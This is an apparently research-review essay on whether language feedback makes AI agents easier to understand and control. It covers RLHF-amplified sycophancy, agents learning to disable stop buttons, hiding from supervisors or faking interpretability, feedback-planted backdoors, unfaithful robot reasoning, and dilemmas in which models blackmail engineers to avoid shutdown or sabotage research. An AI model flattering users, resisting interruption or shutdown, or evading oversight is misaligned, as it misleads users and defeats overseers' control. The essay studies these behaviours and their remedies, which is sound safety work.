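Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns a reward $r$ from people's choices between answers and then trains the model to earn it. Ideally, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

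$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes it towards the reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. If agreeing earns 1, correcting the user earns 0.5 and $\beta = 2$, the chance of agreement rises to

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2} + 0.7\,e^{1}} \approx 0.54.$$

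With the same rewards, a model that started at 1% agreement would rise only to about 3%, so a model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer is partly protected. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to 30%. To apply the penalty, developers need a way to tell when an answer endorses a false belief.

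Sycophancy also has causes other than people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

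These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which explains how training amplifies a tendency the model already has. They also mean that leaving user ratings out of training would not rid a model of sycophancy. To measure what users taught a model, developers have to test it before user feedback begins. Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed sets of preferences, so their results are weaker evidence about agents that keep adapting to their own users, like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

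### Whether words would have helped

All these training methods reduced people's reactions to ratings, rewards or choices between answers. Full sentences might have helped in some cases. A user who discovers that there is no ticket can identify the lie by writing "you told me it was booked", whereas a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* makes a similar point about coding tasks with hundreds of steps, where the final reward may not show which step went wrong. With GPT-4o, the experts' verbal impressions were a better warning than the numbers, but OpenAI gave the numbers more weight.

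People can only describe problems they know about. A user who wrongly believes that a booking succeeded will probably write "great, thanks". Someone who enjoys flattery will also praise it in writing, so training on written replies, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, still gives the agent an incentive to please. Written feedback helps most when the person can see what went wrong and a rating alone wouldn't convey it.

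### When an interruption becomes a lesson

People sometimes stop a robot for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it is working. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors and avoid its more important job, even though the person was only trying to protect it.

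Whether the robot learns this depends on how its algorithm estimates future reward. Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa both estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

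Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action $a_{\text{next}}$ that came next, even if a person forced it. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, which is more than sorting boxes is worth. Sarsa averages over the interruptions and values going outside at 0.5, which is less than sorting boxes is worth.

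Orseau and Armstrong prove that an interrupted Q-learning agent still converges on the policy that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa does the same if designers replace the forced action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Both results require designers to treat the interruption as something the agent did, not as an event in its environment. People also cannot interrupt every time early in training, because the agent would never learn what happens when it is left alone.

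Q-learning alone does not prevent an agent from learning to resist interruption. The simulated agent in *Enter the Matrix* (2017) kept a table of Q-values, but after interruptions during training it learned to take a detour to disable the stop button and then return to its task. The paper's remedy is to show the agent a simulation in which it keeps working while the real robot follows a fixed policy. This requires a convincing simulation of the robot's surroundings.

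Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other algorithms and other kinds of interference. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolutionary algorithms, favor policies that avoid interruptions that lower the total. They may produce an agent that hides from its supervisor or, if supervisors stop any agent they cannot interpret, one that only looks interpretable. An algorithm that ignores interference, however, also fails to learn to avoid damaging itself.

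Many language-model agents train with GRPO or similar policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. If a user's "stop" ends an attempt with a low score, training could favour behaviour that makes the user less likely to say it. Discarding interrupted attempts is not a reliable solution, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this probably introduces its own bias.

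A partner who speaks can explain why they interrupted the robot. "Stop, it's raining" gives the robot no reason to change how it carries things, but "stop, you're tilting the mug" does. QuickLAP, which combines steering with speech, uses the driver's words to decide which parts of a steering correction to learn from. A similar method could help a robot decide whether to learn anything from being stopped.

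### Mistaken and inconsistent partners

Honest partners can also be wrong, and even when they are right, an agent may misread their silence or intentions, or mistake which object they mean. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Kim and Khashabi on how models respond when a user disputes an answer. Models were more likely to give in when the user gave detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal criticism. Self-distillation could make this worse by carrying these concessions into the model's first answers. A mistaken user who explains at length might then do more lasting damage than one who clicks a thumbs-down.

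*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making models less deferential, an obvious remedy, can also stop them from changing their answers when the user is right. Its experiments are preliminary, but the difficulty is real, because an agent that ignored its partner to avoid bad corrections could not learn from good ones.

Someone in a hurry might ask for a shorter answer without wanting short answers forever, so it may be better to limit where each correction applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable reason for a lasting change. Its method tries to apply each change only where the feedback supports it. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes only that a user's feedback improves the next answer on average, which allows for cases where the model misunderstands,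 or where the user moves on to the next part of the task or changes goals. Developers could look for users who keep reversing their own corrections, and for changes that appear in unrelated tasks.

### When users disagree

If several people teach the same agent, it cannot always satisfy them all. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. When the parents in Armstrong and colleagues' example disagree, the child asks whichever one will give it the easier goal.

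Training one model on everyone's replies favours whoever replies most, unless developers correct for this. In Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL, every scored reply supplies training data, so a user who complains constantly can outweigh several who rarely comment. The system gives each conversation an identifier to keep users' sessions separate, but when users share a model, their feedback still changes the same weights. The model can then get worse for a minority of users while average satisfaction rises, so developers need to check results for different groups.

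UPSHIFT leaves the shared model unchanged and steers it separately for each user. This reduces conflicts over preferences such as tone, but it does not settle disagreements between people who share an environment, such as whether a household robot should vacuum at night. Williams and colleagues also expect targeted manipulation to get worse if each user has their own version of a model, since that version can adapt to the user's weaknesses.

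### Hostile feedback

Some people may give false feedback deliberately. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies agents that turn feedback into written skills and save them for later tasks, so corrupted feedback can become a lasting rule. A rule that takes effect only in particular circumstances is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests may miss it. The paper argues that this makes the source of feedback a security concern, and notes that agents that update themselves can also drift without any attacker. The model that singled out 2% of its users had learned something very like a backdoor without anyone planting it.

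Some attacks leave traces. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for bursts of feedback, ratings that arrive at regular intervals, and sudden changes in the overall pattern. One of its examples is a fivefold rise in top ratings for a single tool, all from one region. It also suggests recording how much authority each source of feedback has.

Developers can also limit how much influence any one person has. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a guarantee for a method that adjusts a model using many users' preferences. To have a significant effect, an attacker must control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, though that is only a tenth of the share needed before. The guarantee does not extend to free-text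 corrections, where a person can ask for a much more specific change in one message.

If hostile feedback gets through anyway, a record of where each lesson came from makes the bad lessons easier to remove. Without one, developers may have to return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and lose the useful lessons as well.

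## Testing whether the agent is easier to understand

People could catch a bad lesson earlier if they could see what an agent had learned. An agent that learns through language gives them more to inspect than one that learns only from rewards. IMAGINE keeps its goals as sentences, so anyone can read what it is trying to do. It also turns each goal into a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies every object's features by them, so people can see from the numbers which features count for that goal. For "grasp any red thing", the numbers for colour might be close to 1 and those for size close to 0. Models that learn to predict critiques, like Song and colleagues' model, can write down what a partner is likely to object to. Some agents answer questions about what they know, and some robots write out their reasoning before they move.

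Most of this helps an observer understand an action, but understanding what the agent has learned is harder. If IMAGINE carries water to a lamp, the goal "grow red lamp" explains the trip, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned that lamps never grow, or what it would do with a door. The list of goals can also mislead, because it may include a goal such as "go top left" that the agent never recognises as achieved.

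An observer could ask the agent what it has learned. In *Teaching LLMs Naturally*, Patania, Annese and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o teach another about ten invented alien species. After each of the teacher's turns, the learner summarised its understanding in a sentence or two. At the end it wrote out all fifty facts about the species, then used them in a game of Twenty Questions to work out which of eight species the other player had in mind. Learners that reproduced the facts accurately did not always play well. A good summary therefore shows that the information reached the agent, but not what the agent will do with it. GPT-4o's weights never changed, so the learner could look back at the lesson in the conversation. An agent that has absorbed a lesson into its weights has no such text to consult, so there is even less reason to trust its account.

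### What the teachability checklist found

Sigaud and colleagues used research on children to list 19 properties that matter in teaching, and marked which of them existing agents had. Two of the properties concern what a learner reveals to its teacher. A learner has *task-based transparency* if it shows its abilities by performing or imitating a task. It has *social communication-based transparency* if it gives feedback on its understanding or asks questions.

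| Agent | Shows its abilities through action | Communicates about its own learning |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Yes | No |
| DECSTR | No | No |
| GANGSTR with Help Me Explore | Yes | No |
| Interactive RL agents | Yes | Yes |

Sigaud and colleagues count an agent with a programmed teacher as transparent if the teacher reacts to the agent's behaviour. IMAGINE gets a "yes" because its partner, a program, describes what the agent has done. This doesn't show that people can understand the agent, since no person had to learn anything by watching it.

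A year earlier, Cédric Colas and colleagues had described the same agent, IMAGINE, as a step towards "more explainable" robots. Colas and one of those colleagues, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also worked on the checklist. The two assessments are compatible because readable goals can make a robot easier to explain even if it never reports on its learning. But IMAGINE cannot indicate which words it is unsure about, which a teacher needs to know to correct a misunderstanding. Interactive RL agents, which rely on a human teacher and set no goals of their own, did better on this part of the checklist. The marks are the researchers' interpretation of published work, so they reflect what designers built and don't measure how well people understood it.

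Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had already shown why this kind of communication matters in *Teachable robots* (2008). In their study, people trained Sophie, a simulated RL robot, to bake a cake. Sophie's algorithm treated each reward as a judgement on what it had just done, but people also used rewards to guide what it would do next, for example by rewarding an object they wanted it to pick up. Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a separate way to offer guidance, and made Sophie look at the objects it was considering before it acted, which showed when it was unsure. People gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not, so they taught it better. Sophie showed its uncertainty through gaze alone, so an agent doesn't necessarily need language to be transparent.

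### Two tests of an agent's words

If an agent uses words, one test is whether people predict its behaviour better with the words than without them. Another is whether changing the words changes its behaviour.

In an invented example, a gripper writes a sentence before each attempt, such as "I will water the tree". Observers who see only the scene predict its next action correctly 40% of the time, while those who also read the sentence are right 70% of the time. Experimenters then run 100 trials in which they replace the sentence with another, such as "I will pick up the lamp", and change nothing else. The gripper does what the new sentence describes in 30 of the trials.

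If the gripper picks up the lamp in 30 of 100 trials after the edit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. The 30% figure may also exaggerate the influence of the words. If the gripper would have picked up the lamp in 10 of those 30 trials anyway, the edit accounts for only about 20. Experimenters therefore need to run the same trials with the original sentence.

The words can help people predict the gripper's movements without causing them, because the gripper's network produces both from the same camera image. When the image shows a dry tree beside a supply of water, the network is likely to write "I will water the tree" and to move the gripper towards the water. Similarly, a barometer helps people predict rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

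Such a sentence is useful for predicting what the gripper will do next, but rewriting it will usually fail to correct the gripper. Prediction may also fail in an unfamiliar scene, where the image might affect the sentence and the movement differently.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make a related distinction. Written reasoning is *functional* if it improves an agent's performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the agent reached its decision. Their strictest standard of faithfulness is a version of the word-editing test. In simplified form, it requires

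$$P(a \mid \text{do}(z), o) = P(a \mid z),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $z$ is the reasoning, $a$ is the action, and $\text{do}(z)$ means that an experimenter has written $z$ in place of the agent's own text. If the equation holds, the observation affects the action only through the reasoning. Overwriting "keep to the lane" with "turn right" must then make the car turn right.

People may not want every robot to meet this demanding standard. A perfectly faithful car would steer into a wall if its text were edited to include that instruction. A fair test therefore uses edits that the agent could safely carry out.

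### Asking people to predict

Researchers call the first property *simulatability*, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures it in a human study. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and a yes-or-no follow-up question. They guessed how the model would answer the follow-up, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The instructions told them to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Otherwise, people who knew the right answers could score well on a model that was usually right without understanding it.

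People can guess better the second time even without an explanation, so a study like this also needs a control group that guesses twice without one. The explanation in this study also addressed the same question participants had to answer, so it could reveal the answer. To test whether people understand an agent, experimenters should show them its explanation in one situation and ask what it will do in another. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, earlier research that changed the inputs in this way found that models' explanations were inconsistent.

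Studies with people are slow, so researchers have begun using language models instead to guess another model's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model may bypass the explanation and guess the answer from the question alone. Its score is then weak evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

Asking people how well they understand an agent is easier than testing their understanding, but it measures how well they think they understand it. QuickLAP's drivers, for instance, found it more understandable but not significantly more predictable.

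### Robots that write before they move

Most of the evidence on whether an agent's words match its actions comes from robots that write out their reasoning. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language-action model to write down the task, a plan, the current step, the direction to move, and the positions of its gripper and the objects around it before each movement. On a real arm with a familiar camera view, it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a model trained on the same recordings without the reasoning.

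The robot's written reasoning could reveal why an attempt failed. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, the text showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues report that the reasoning often correlated strongly with the robot's actions, but they warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

Some of this correlation may come from how the training data was made. Other models wrote the reasoning afterwards, without any record of what the people controlling the robot had been thinking, and software derived phrases such as "move left" from the arm's movement over the next four steps. The robot therefore learned to write text that fitted its movements, so the text would predict the movements well whether or not they depended on it.

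Zawalski and colleagues also changed the robot's written reasoning. On their hardest tasks, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Models without written reasoning received the comment through a rewritten instruction and benefited less. The written reasoning therefore did influence this robot's behaviour, at least when it added information the robot had missed.

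Later work showed that training on written reasoning can improve a robot even when it writes none while acting. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples with reasoning, but randomly left the reasoning out of some of them. When tested without writing any reasoning, the model succeeded on about 90% of simulated tasks, roughly as often as a model that wrote everything out, and ran about three times as fast. Adding meaningless tokens instead of reasoning gave no benefit. Learning to write the reasoning had evidently taught the network to notice useful features of the scene. A robot that performs better after training on reasoning therefore may not be following what it writes. On real robots, the model that wrote its reasoning still performed best, so the text probably helped there too.

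*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot depends on its reasoning by cutting the text short. If $A$ is the action after all the reasoning and $A_i$ the action after only the first $i$ steps of it, the score is the distance between them:

$$AF_i = \lVert A - A_i \rVert_1.$$

A large distance means the missing text mattered. The distance was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, so its movements were much the same with or without reasoning. The paper suggests this is because the model had first learned to act without reasoning. The distance measures whether the text affects the robot's movements, but not whether the robot does what the text describes.

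### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

A robot can also fail to do what it has written because it lacks the skill. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot to write a plan for each stage of a task. On familiar tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because its movements did not follow them. For example, it might write that it would pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

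To remedy this, they check the movements against the plan before the robot makes them. The robot generates ten sequences of movements, a simulator predicts how each would end, and a model that can interpret images checks whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8 percentage points, to at least 94%. It helped most when the researchers changed the background and camera position. Success under those conditions reached 45%, over 17 points more than with the next best method.

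The check makes the robot's words more reliable because it rejects movements that don't match them, but it cannot fix a bad plan. The check also predicted outcomes using the same simulator the robot worked in, so its predictions were unusually good. In a real kitchen, it would need a learned model of how objects behave.

Foutter and colleagues trained a self-driving car with rewards for both consistent reasoning and accurate paths. A model checked five links in the car's reasoning, including whether its description fitted the scene and whether its planned path fitted its stated decision. On driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% when the reward covered only the path. The path error was slightly larger with the combined reward, at 4.32 instead of 4.17.

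Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since a car could learn to write a plausible explanation for a decision it reached some other way. Unfamiliar scenes are a better test. The researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. One car, trained only on path accuracy, wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The car with the consistency reward recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the others. These numbers are too small to show a real advantage, and all the cars did badly.

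### Changing a robot's words

Two teams edited the reasoning of the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, and got results that seem to conflict. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tasks all set in one scene, so the robot could identify the task only from language. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

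| Instruction | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning in the last row is what the robot wrote when given the right instruction. Supplying it raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and the robot improved on all ten tasks. If the reasoning had merely restated what the camera showed, replacing it would have changed nothing. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points before the experiment.

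In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction correct and changed only the robot's reasoning. In 100 simulated attempts, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with accurate reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the actions stated in its reasoning, for example by replacing "grasp" with "release". None of these differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

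They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the robot's written reasoning. After the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved in the stated direction only 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining cases. Some of the cases without movement may not be mismatches, because the robot writes new reasoning every ten steps and may still be on its way to the object. That delay is less likely to explain the opposite movements. When the robot wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

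Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to steer the robot's reasoning towards accurate statements as the robot wrote it. The robot's statements about whether it was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, so the new text would have given an observer a better account of the scene. The robot's success rate stayed at about 78%.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from whether the instruction was correct. Trinh and colleagues gave the robot a wrong instruction, so it could find the right goal only in the reasoning. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the robot had a correct instruction and the camera image, so it had little need for its own text. Other results from Trinh and colleagues fit this explanation. Naming the wrong objects in the reasoning cut success by about 20 points on the tasks where only language identifies the goal, but by 3 to 6 points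 on three other sets of tasks.

A different model may depend on its words much more. When Karnik and colleagues applied the same steering to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, its behaviour did change. In one scene, the car was about to turn at a yellow arrow because it had detected a green light for traffic going straight. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop. In the 300 hardest simulated drives, steering more than doubled the number of statements about braking and nearly tripled the total loss of speed after them. Collisions fell from 15.3% of drives to 10.7%.

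In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning while keeping the images and instructions the same cut its score on navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. A further test indicated that the model was following the conclusion of the new reasoning, not just copying phrases such as "turn right". Replacing the reasoning affected detailed paths far less, raising the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A robot that follows its stated reasoning in one kind of task may therefore not do so in another.

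### A fairer test of the 2020 claim

These robots learned from annotated recordings to write reasoning, and no partner talked to them as they learned. The results show how far to trust a robot's words, but not whether teaching it through language makes it easier to understand.

IMAGINE's goal sentences should do better on the word-editing test than most written reasoning. The policy's only instruction is the goal it receives as input, so replacing "grasp red cat" with "grow red cat" should change its behaviour. Knowing the goal would also help people predict the result, since the agent usually reaches goals its partner has described. Knowing the goal would help less when the agent has invented it, such as growing a lamp.

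To test the claim, researchers could train one gripper on descriptions and another on thumbs-ups until both were equally skilled. People would then predict what each gripper would do in new scenes, and half of them would be able to read its current goal. If people predicted the language-taught gripper's behaviour better even without seeing its goal, the teaching would have made that behaviour easier to understand. If the advantage appeared only when they could read the goal, engineers might get the same benefit by labelling the other gripper's goals in plain English. The researchers could also ask people which tasks each gripper would still fail after another week of training, to test whether they understood how it learns as well as how it acts.

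## Testing whether the agent is easier to control

Someone who can predict exactly what a gripper will do may still be unable to change what it does. To test control, experimenters have to let people try to change an agent's behaviour, then check what changed and how long the change lasted.

### A fair comparison

Suppose experimenters train copies of the same gripper in three ways: some learn alone, some receive thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from a person, and some hear sentences. Each gripper should get the same amount of human time, measured in minutes rather than messages because a sentence takes longer than a click. For the grippers that learn alone, a programmer spends those minutes adjusting the reward function, the usual way to redirect such an agent. Training continues until all the grippers are equally good at growing plants. Otherwise, a gripper might seem easier to redirect just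 because it is more skilled.

Each person then gets ten more minutes to teach the gripper to put lamps on a shelf and to stop carrying water to them. People use the same kind of feedback as before, since thumbs-ups alone don't teach a gripper to understand sentences. The experimenters test the gripper straight away, in familiar scenes and with lamps and shelves it has never seen, and check whether it still grows plants. They test it again after it has practised alone for a week.

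The results below are invented. Each group has 40 grippers, and each gripper gets one trial per test.

| Test | Alone, reward rewritten | Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a lamp on the shelf | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| Still carries water to lamps (lower is better) | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Puts a lamp on the shelf after a week alone | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Puts an unfamiliar lamp on an unfamiliar shelf | 30% | 35% | 60% |
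| Still grows plants (90% before the changes) | 80% | 85% | 65% |

Comparing the last two columns shows what words add to a person's attention. Sentences succeeded in giving the gripper a new job 25 percentage points more often, though with so few grippers the true difference could be from about 6 to 44 points. The 15-point difference in the watering habit could be chance. After the grippers had spent a week alone, the advantage of sentences was gone, because only 20 grippers still did the new job, down from 34. Sentences also harmed plant growing more, which nobody had asked to change.

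Averaging the five rows would hide these differences. Someone who needs a gripper for an afternoon should instruct it in language, while someone who plans to leave it unattended for a month might do better training it with thumbs-ups. A separate test should check whether each gripper stops when told. Orseau and Armstrong showed with their warehouse robot that this depends partly on the learning algorithm.

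### Advice and critique

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) compared two ways of talking to an agent. Twenty-four people, none of them experts in machine learning, each trained two agents by voice to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simple computer game. Both agents used the same RL algorithm.

One agent learned from critique. People could say whatever they liked about its last move, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time", and a program turned each comment into scalar feedback by classifying it as positive or negative. The other agent took advice and understood only "up", "down", "left" and "right". When someone said "right", it immediately moved right and kept going for several steps before returning to its own policy. It also recorded the advice for every position it passed through and followed that advice whenever it came back, unless newer advice had replaced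 it.

People found the advice agent less frustrating and more intelligent than the critique agent, and better at doing the task as they intended. It was also clearer to them how the advice agent used what they said. The advice agent earned more reward after less training time, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. Critique comes after a move, so it cannot prevent that move. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) reports that one participant "felt powerless to direct future actions" of the critique agent, especially when it was about to jump into the radioactive pit.

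This is evidence about people's sense of control, but only weak evidence about language. People gave critique in free speech, and they gave advice with only four words, which arrow keys could have replaced. They may also have preferred the advice agent because it always obeyed, while the critique agent only treated comments as information about which moves were good.

A second study by Feigh and Krening suggests that obedience matters a great deal. Another 24 people trained four agents with the same four words. One agent followed each piece of advice for a single step and another for five steps. A third decided at random whether to follow it during those five steps, and the last waited two seconds before following it. The agent that obeyed at once for five steps frustrated people least, and the delayed agent frustrated them most. The former also earned more reward than the random and delayed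 agents, with less advice. Since the vocabulary was the same throughout, these differences came from how the agents followed the advice.

Krening also tested the advice agent with a simulated teacher. With two pieces of advice, the agent took the shortest route, which passed next to the radiation, and earned 102 points in every game. With four, it took a safer route that was two steps longer and earned 100. It kept to this route even though the shorter one earned more, whereas Kuhlmann's football players could unlearn any advice that lowered their reward. In the fair comparison, Krening's agent would probably do well at taking a new direction and keeping to it. It might do badly in unfamiliar scenes, because it stores advice separately for each position.

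Testing with a simulated teacher nearly led to the wrong conclusion about how long the agent should follow advice. When the teacher gave advice on a random 20% of steps, agents that followed each piece of advice for five steps did worse than those that followed it for one. The five-step agents kept walking into walls, and the teacher often failed to correct them. Krening points out that a person would have noticed and spoken up. A test of control therefore needs real people, though simulations can help prepare it.

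### What other studies compared

Later work supports the preference for advice. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who advised an agent on its next action used a larger share of their chances to intervene than people who rated its last one. Both groups said they were happy with how much they had engaged. When people reacted slowly, advice was more likely than a rating to still be correct, because the right action in the driving task often stayed the same from one step to the next. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the numerical rewards people give are usually not the best ones for teaching, and advising actions is less frustrating because it has an immediate effect.

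In a master's thesis, Kircher came closer to a three-way comparison by testing advice and feedback from real users against an RL baseline. Human help nearly always sped up learning, and it let agents learn some tasks that the baseline could not. Advice worked better than feedback in most of the experiments with people. These results don't show whether the agents were easier to control after learning.

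Krening's game was also unusually easy to teach. It never changed and people could see all of it, so they usually knew the right move. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) points out that real teachers often have limited knowledge and have to advise an agent while still learning about its surroundings. An agent that always obeys such a teacher will repeat the teacher's mistakes.

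Experiments with simulated partners cover other parts of the comparison. Nguyen et al. and Song et al. compared language with scalar feedback, but measured task success rather than ease of control. The OpenClaw-RL experiments tested whether an assistant kept to users' preferences in later sessions, and Kleine Buening et al. tested whether a model adapted when a simulated user's preferences changed.

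None of these studies gave people equal time with all three kinds of agent, then left the agents to practise alone and checked whether the change lasted. None measured, in the same experiment, how a correction affected the rest of the agent's behaviour. Without these tests, it is hard to say whether language makes agents easier to control or only quicker to teach.

### Whether reasons make a change last

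The sentences in these experiments mostly told agents what to do. A partner can also use language to explain why, which isn't possible with a thumbs-up. If a gripper learns that it shouldn't water a lamp because water damages electrical things, it has some reason not to water a radio either.

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) found that explanations help RL agents learn how things are related and what causes what, but learning this is different from keeping to a correction.

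Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested something closer to control in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave language models fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it took the unethical option.

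| Extra training text | Amount, in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour, but training on them made only a modest difference. For the third row, the researchers had a model write the examples with added instructions in its prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, much as self-distillation removes a critique. Examples written this way were more likely to discuss why the model should refuse.

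The last row is the most striking, because the model never practised the situation it was tested on. It was trained on conversations in which a person described an ethical problem and the model gave thoughtful advice, and this changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice did best overall on a broader set of alignment tests. Training directly on refusals improved the scores on the dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it hides a problem without fixing it.

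It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. In the final step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in ways other than giving better reasons. Kutasov and colleagues present the importance of ethical reasoning as a hypothesis.

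Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect of training would last. They trained models on documents about the constitution, then continued with RL, and the improvement survived. But this RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would use RL that rewards something else, like the gripper's week of practice alone. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if it were rewarded for cheating.

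OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make good choices. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that make bad choices, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

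On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good choices did best and the copy trained on bad choices did worst. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two scored about the same. In tests where they acted as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. The documents had explained why each AI rejected the alternative, so including reasons was not enough to make the differences carry over reliably to other kinds of tests.

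The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI's copy trained on good choices behaved better than the other two in a blackmail scenario, the kind of test on which Anthropic saw its gains. The training methods also differed. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conversations and got their best results from carefully rewritten advice, whereas OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

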